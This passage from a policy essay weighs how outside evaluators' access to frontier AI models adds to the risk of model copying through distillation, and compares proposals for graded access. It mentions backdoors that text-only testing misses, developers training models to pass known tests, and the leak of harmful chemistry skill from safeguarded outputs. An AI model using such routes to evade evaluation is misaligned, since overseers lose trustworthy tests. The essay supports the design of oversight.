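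Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. They rate the risk of model theft as medium for access to queries and outputs, because of distillation, and high for read access to a model's internals. "High" means that theft would be significantly harder without that access, which is close to judging marginal risk. But they give query access the same rating whether or not customers can buy it, and that difference matters a lot.

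### An evaluator with 50,000 queries

Suppose a developer lets an outside evaluator make 50,000 queries, each of which returns 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The total is

50,000 × 20,000 = 1 billion tokens.

This amount is small compared with the alleged campaigns. Anthropic attributed about 3,000 times as many exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. This amount is also less than a quarter of the text that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. But it would be plenty for teaching a narrow skill, since Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score on a maths competition with 1,000 traces.

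The usefulness of the billion tokens would also depend on how varied the prompts were. Libon and colleagues count a copier's queries separately from its different prompts, and evaluators often have few different prompts. An evaluator who wants reliable statistics might run 500 tasks 100 times each. A copier would learn less from those answers than from one answer to each of 50,000 different tasks, though it could still learn something from 500 well-chosen tasks.

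If the developer already sells access to the model, the evaluator could buy the same answers for $10,000, assuming a price of $10 per million tokens. A dishonest evaluator could do that without joining any programme, so the programme adds to the copying risk only by saving them that money.

This holds only if the evaluator gets the same access as customers, under the same limits. If the provider exempts an evaluator's account from monitoring or from altered answers, the evaluator or anyone else who gets into the account can copy the model more easily. Hurel and colleagues list stolen evaluator credentials as a risk at every level of access. A company that the provider refuses to sell to would gain the most from stealing them.

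Customers can't query a model before its release, so the baseline for that model is zero, although they can still learn from the developer's older models. If the release comes 20 working days later, a copier inside the evaluation programme gains a head start of about a month. If the developer never puts the model on general sale, as with Claude Mythos Preview, the answers the evaluator receives might be the only ones a copier could get, and nearly all the risk of copying the model's new abilities comes from the evaluator's access.

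Evaluators may also see the model's raw reasoning where customers see a summary. DeepSeek's distilled models show how much students can learn from complete traces, but not how much more they learn from raw traces than from summaries. The model trained on o1's finished solutions isn't a fair comparison, because it was a different student with a different teacher and much less data. A fair estimate would require training two students on the same teacher's answers, one with raw traces and one with summaries.

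Kaunismaa and colleagues closed about 40% of a gap in harmful chemistry ability using only a safeguarded model's harmless answers, so text access to such a model already gives away substantial dangerous skill. They also found that training on harmful answers worked better, so removing the safeguards would give away more. An evaluator could ask a model without safeguards for harmful help directly, but a copy would keep giving that help after the evaluator's access ended.

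### What text alone cannot show an evaluator

A provider could avoid any added risk by giving evaluators only the access customers can buy, but the evaluations would be weaker. Casper and colleagues argue that testers who see only inputs and outputs can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so they tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and unusual ways round its safeguards. When a dangerous request fails, they may not be able to tell whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, or the model didn't know the answer. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't settle this, because its explanations often don't match the computation that produced the answer.

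For example, an auditor might suspect that a model flatters its users by adapting to their politics. With only text, the auditor can compare many conversations, but finding no differences proves little. With access to activations, the model's internal numbers, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict whether the user has described themselves as liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way.

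This test needn't expose much to a copier, because the provider can run the classifier on its own servers and return only the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, where the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't take the parameters away. In one version, the evaluator writes and tests the analysis on a mock model, and the provider then runs it on the real one. Building an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open problem when they wrote in 2024.

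Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers to find out which kinds of research need deeper access. Tests of what a model can do mostly needed only automated prompting, though researchers also wanted fine-tuning to bring out abilities that prompting misses. Research on a model's internal workings needed nearly every kind of access. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said lack of access had determined or limited which projects they took on.

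Some of the gaps Bucknall and Trager found were in information about models rather than access to them. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer hadn't used it. The developer could have prevented the mistake by disclosing this earlier, without giving anyone more of the model's answers to train on. But Bucknall and Trager warn that publishing facts such as a model's size may encourage others to build one as large.

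Several interviewees thought tools for reading a model's internals were too immature to support confident claims about safety, and Bucknall and Trager left internals out of the research interface they recommended. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats text access as the minimum for an audit and notes that text access avoids some risks of stronger access. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues still counted access to internals as experimental because outside evaluators had tried it only on open models.

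### Proposals for graded access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Access Level 1 is black-box access with basic information about the model. Level 2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning without filters and more detail about the developer's own tests. Level 3 adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choosing. They expect Level 1 to suit minor updates and Level 3 to suit models with large jumps in ability. They think developers could offer Level 2 today with little security risk.

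The levels rank access by how far it goes inside the model, but this is a poor guide to how much the access helps a copier. Level 1 already includes models before release, versions without refusal training, raw reasoning and the option to switch off the filters. The 50,000 queries carry added distillation risk because of these conditions. The log-probabilities added at Level 2 probably help a copier only slightly more. Yet Charnock and colleagues describe black-box access as keeping strong security guarantees, and they concentrate on what log-probabilities and internals might reveal. They read the European code as requiring at least Level 1, which would mean that developers who sign it have to take on most of the added distillation risk.

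Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels but move raw reasoning up to Level 2, which fits the copying risk better. They also name distillation as a threat. Their safeguards include watermarked outputs, access limited to the agreed tests, rules for storing and deleting transcripts, and a contractual ban on "distillation-style" logging of data.

The ban would be hard to apply as written, because evaluators have to save the model's answers to score them, check odd results and let others review the work. Those same saved answers could also be used for training. A contract could more sensibly forbid training on the answers and set a date for deleting them. Such terms are easier to enforce against an evaluator than against an anonymous customer, because the provider knows who the evaluator is and can sue. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be a smaller risk than a company's own staff,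 whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Bucknall and Trager would give more access to researchers who are more trusted. Many would get basic access, and a few who had signed confidentiality agreements would get more. A board independent of the company's own research would decide each case. By 2023 they had noticed that abilities could spread through imitation models even with basic access. A board that judged requests by marginal risk would also consider what the applicant could already buy, and might approve log-probabilities for a released model more readily than plain text from an unreleased one.

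Hurel and colleagues also want developers to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, which could reveal someone collecting training data. But the developer would then see the tests. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Bucknall and Trager suggest an independent intermediary between developers and researchers. It could check the queries for signs of copying and keep the test questions from the developer.
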